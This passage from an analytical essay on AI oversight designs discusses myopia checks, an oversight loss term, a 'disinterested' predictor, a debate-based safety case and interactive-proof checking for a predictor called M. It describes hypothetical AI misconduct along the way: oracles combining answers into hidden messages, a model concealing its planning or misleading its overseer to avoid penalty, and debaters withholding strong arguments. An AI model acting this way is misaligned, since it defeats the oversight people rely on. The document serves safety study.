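Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of answers that are unlikely to manipulate anyone. Developers could do this with the yes-or-no version of M by rounding its probabilities to 32 possible values, so that each answer carries only five bits of information. But two answers can convey any of 1,024 messages, so two oracles might combine harmless answers into a dangerous message. The open-ended version of M would lose most of this protection.

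### Inspecting M's objective

A model with some other goal could predict judges well during training simply because it expects this to get it deployed. Cross-examination doesn't help with M, so Hubinger adds an oversight term to each model's loss. The judge inspects the model with M's help, and the model's loss depends partly on what she concludes. For M, one formula that fits his description is

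L = L₀ + λb,

where L₀ is the ordinary prediction loss, b is the probability the judge gives that M is not myopic, and λ sets how much this counts. If planning ahead would lower L₀ by 0.10 but raise b only from 0.02 to 0.04, the penalty outweighs the benefit only if λ is greater than 5.

The judge can't be expected to understand a large neural network unaided, so M would have to train on many questions about oversight, such as whether a certain pattern of internal activity indicates planning. Hubinger hopes that M will become a better assistant as it gets better at predicting the judge's considered judgement. But an M that already plans ahead could give her misleading help and so keep b low. Hubinger wants to prevent this by catching planning as soon as it appears, before M can become deceptive. At that stage, however, M may also be a poor assistant, and the judge would have to spot the early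 signs largely by herself.

Myopia verification means checking that a model disregards later reward. Even verifying per-step myopia, which only requires detecting whether a model plans ahead at all, could be difficult with M. To predict a settled answer at once, M may have to work through a long exchange of arguments and replies internally. This could look much like planning, even if M uses it only to make a forecast. Penalising all such reasoning might make M a worse predictor, but an overseer that allowed it would need a way to tell whether M was planning or only simulating a plan.

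Hubinger gives no proof or experiment showing that either method works. A reasonable first test would be to train some models that deliberately plan for later reward, mix them with ordinary ones, and see whether overseers can tell which is which. Even if they could, they might still miss a model that had learnt to conceal its planning.

Hubinger notes that developers could also add this kind of overseer to debate, and that most forms of amplification could use one to check for per-step myopia. Market making has the extra burden of keeping two different models safe during training.

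### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers could try to avoid training that would produce unwanted goals, instead of looking for those goals in a finished model. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of evidence. They call it disinterested because its training never rewards or selects it for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers can't, for instance, choose between versions of the model by comparing how well each version's published forecasts turned out.

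The training data also separate facts from things people have said. "An expert testified that the surgeon was careless" is an observation the model has to explain. "The surgeon was careless" is one possible explanation, and the model estimates its probability. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the model from imitating people, including the goals and deceptions in their writing.

Their safety argument concerns harms that require many mistakes that fit together, such as underestimating the danger of every step in a harmful plan. Models that make such coordinated mistakes should be rare among all the models with a similar training loss. Training that ignores consequences should also have no particular tendency to find them. Bengio and colleagues express this as a bound,

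P(dangerous) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance of getting a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. The argument depends on both quantities being small, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this.

M doesn't meet their conditions. Its predictions influence which argument Adv chooses, the argument influences the judge, and her answer trains M, so its training data aren't fixed. A designer could get closer by recording a batch of conversations and training a new M on them from scratch. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of one model's predictions to enter the data for a later training run. But Adv would have searched for weaknesses in the old M, and the new M might have different weaknesses.

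The two models also predict different things. M predicts what a judge would say, which Bengio and colleagues would record as a statement by a person. Their model directly estimates whether the surgeon was careless. This doesn't require the judge to be right, but the model must learn to explain what people say by what is true, including in fields where the data contain few established facts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of extracting what a model has learned.

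Self-fulfilling predictions are also handled differently. The model estimates what would happen if the system published each possible forecast, and separate code then picks one that would come true. In the company example, this gives 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle would give 6. With the judge who repeats M's confident predictions, both 0.05 and 0.95 would come true, so the code would need an explicit rule for choosing between them. The chosen prediction would still influence her, but people could inspect the rule.

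The bound doesn't cover mistakes caused by limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, questions designed to mislead the model, or interactions between several such models. It also excludes the harm that a single ordinary mistake could cause, which is the main danger in Wei Dai's examples. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process for separating facts from statements must achieve, but don't provide a working algorithm for it.

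### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for a model that helps an AI company with its research. The safety case rests on four claims.

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in debate.
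2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The sketch expresses doubt that anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. It concentrates on a copy of the model that runs experiments in an isolated data centre. A second copy only answers researchers' questions, as M would. The oracle needs its own safety argument, which must address persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice, and researchers who perform worse because they rely on it too much.

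The first claim requires evidence that the debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn them a high reward. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't avoiding such strategies. In market making, developers could freeze M and train a new Adv against it. If the new Adv finds arguments that change the judge's answer in ways M didn't predict, the old one missed them. Finding none is reassuring only if the new Adv isn't avoiding the same arguments. M itself is less of a problem because its loss compares each prediction directly with the judge's answer.

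The second claim depends on good human input, which the authors expect to be one of the hardest parts. This difficulty applies fully to M, which learns to reproduce any systematic mistake its judges make. The sketch limits the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgements, but that would rule out the choice of holiday and the question about liberal democracy, where a person's considered judgement seems most useful.

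The sketch also uses a model to simulate the human judge. The proposed defence is to show that this model isn't capable enough to misrepresent her deliberately, which is plausible because it only has to judge the end of a debate. In market making, M simulates the judge and has to anticipate every argument a strong adversary could find. A model that can do this may well be too capable for the same defence to work.

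To support the third claim, developers would run a debate on every answer the model gives in use and regularly retrain it on the results. Market making could do something similar only if developers kept training Adv and consulting judges. They could save money by running full conversations on only a random sample of questions, but would then find rare mistakes slowly. If users ask 10,000 questions a week and M gets ten of them wrong in the same way, a weekly 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten.

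The fourth claim is about how the system is used, not how it is trained. The sketch's worst-case assumption about every remaining error means the system is acceptable only where a few errors would do little damage before the next round of training. That allows using it to choose a holiday, but not to decide whether to hand power to an AI government, because no later correction could undo that decision.

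### What the user can check

Even if M is reliable on average, a user who sees only the output 0.62 can't tell whether M accounted for the missed appointment, or whether the judge would have given it as much weight as the user would.

For important questions, the user could bring the adversary back. Developers would have to keep an earlier copy or train a new one, since the final one may no longer produce useful arguments. The adversary would present its arguments, and M would revise its prediction after each one. If the prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.35, the user would know that M's opening prediction hadn't accounted for those arguments. If it stayed near 0.62, the user would at least have some arguments to read, though a weak adversary might have missed the important ones. None of this needs a judge, so it would take much less effort than a full conversation. When a lot is at stake, it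 may be worth asking a judge as well and comparing her answer with M's opening prediction.

The open-ended version of M can give reasons, but the user then has to evaluate one model's case for its own answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) asks when a person in this position can safely accept a claim. It notes that in earlier experiments, when a single model had to defend a wrong answer half the time, judges who questioned it were less accurate than judges who watched a debate.

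The proposed solution is to count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. If a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser can pick one of the schedule's J requirements at random and check it against the records. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it. The organiser accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. The model's clarifications may help the organiser choose the next check, but they don't count as evidence.

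More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose a false claim would pass a correctly performed check at most 75% of the time, and the person makes an error in 2% of checks. A false claim then passes each check at most 77% of the time, so 12 checks are enough to keep the chance of accepting it below 5%. A true claim has at least a 78% chance of passing all 12 (0.98¹²), if the model always answers adequately. If the person makes errors in 5% of checks, 14 checks are needed, and a true claim's minimum chance of passing them all falls to 49%. Splitting a long review into small checks helps only if it makes each check easy enough to offset the added chances for error.

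Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure on two sets of difficult exam questions, with language models in both roles and no human participants. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

Their method could help a user check parts of an answer from M, such as the date the surgeon drained the wound. It is much harder to apply to the prediction itself, because it requires a claim that is definitely true or false and checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. No sample of the hospital's records has a known chance of revealing that the judge would have settled on 0.30 instead of 0.62.
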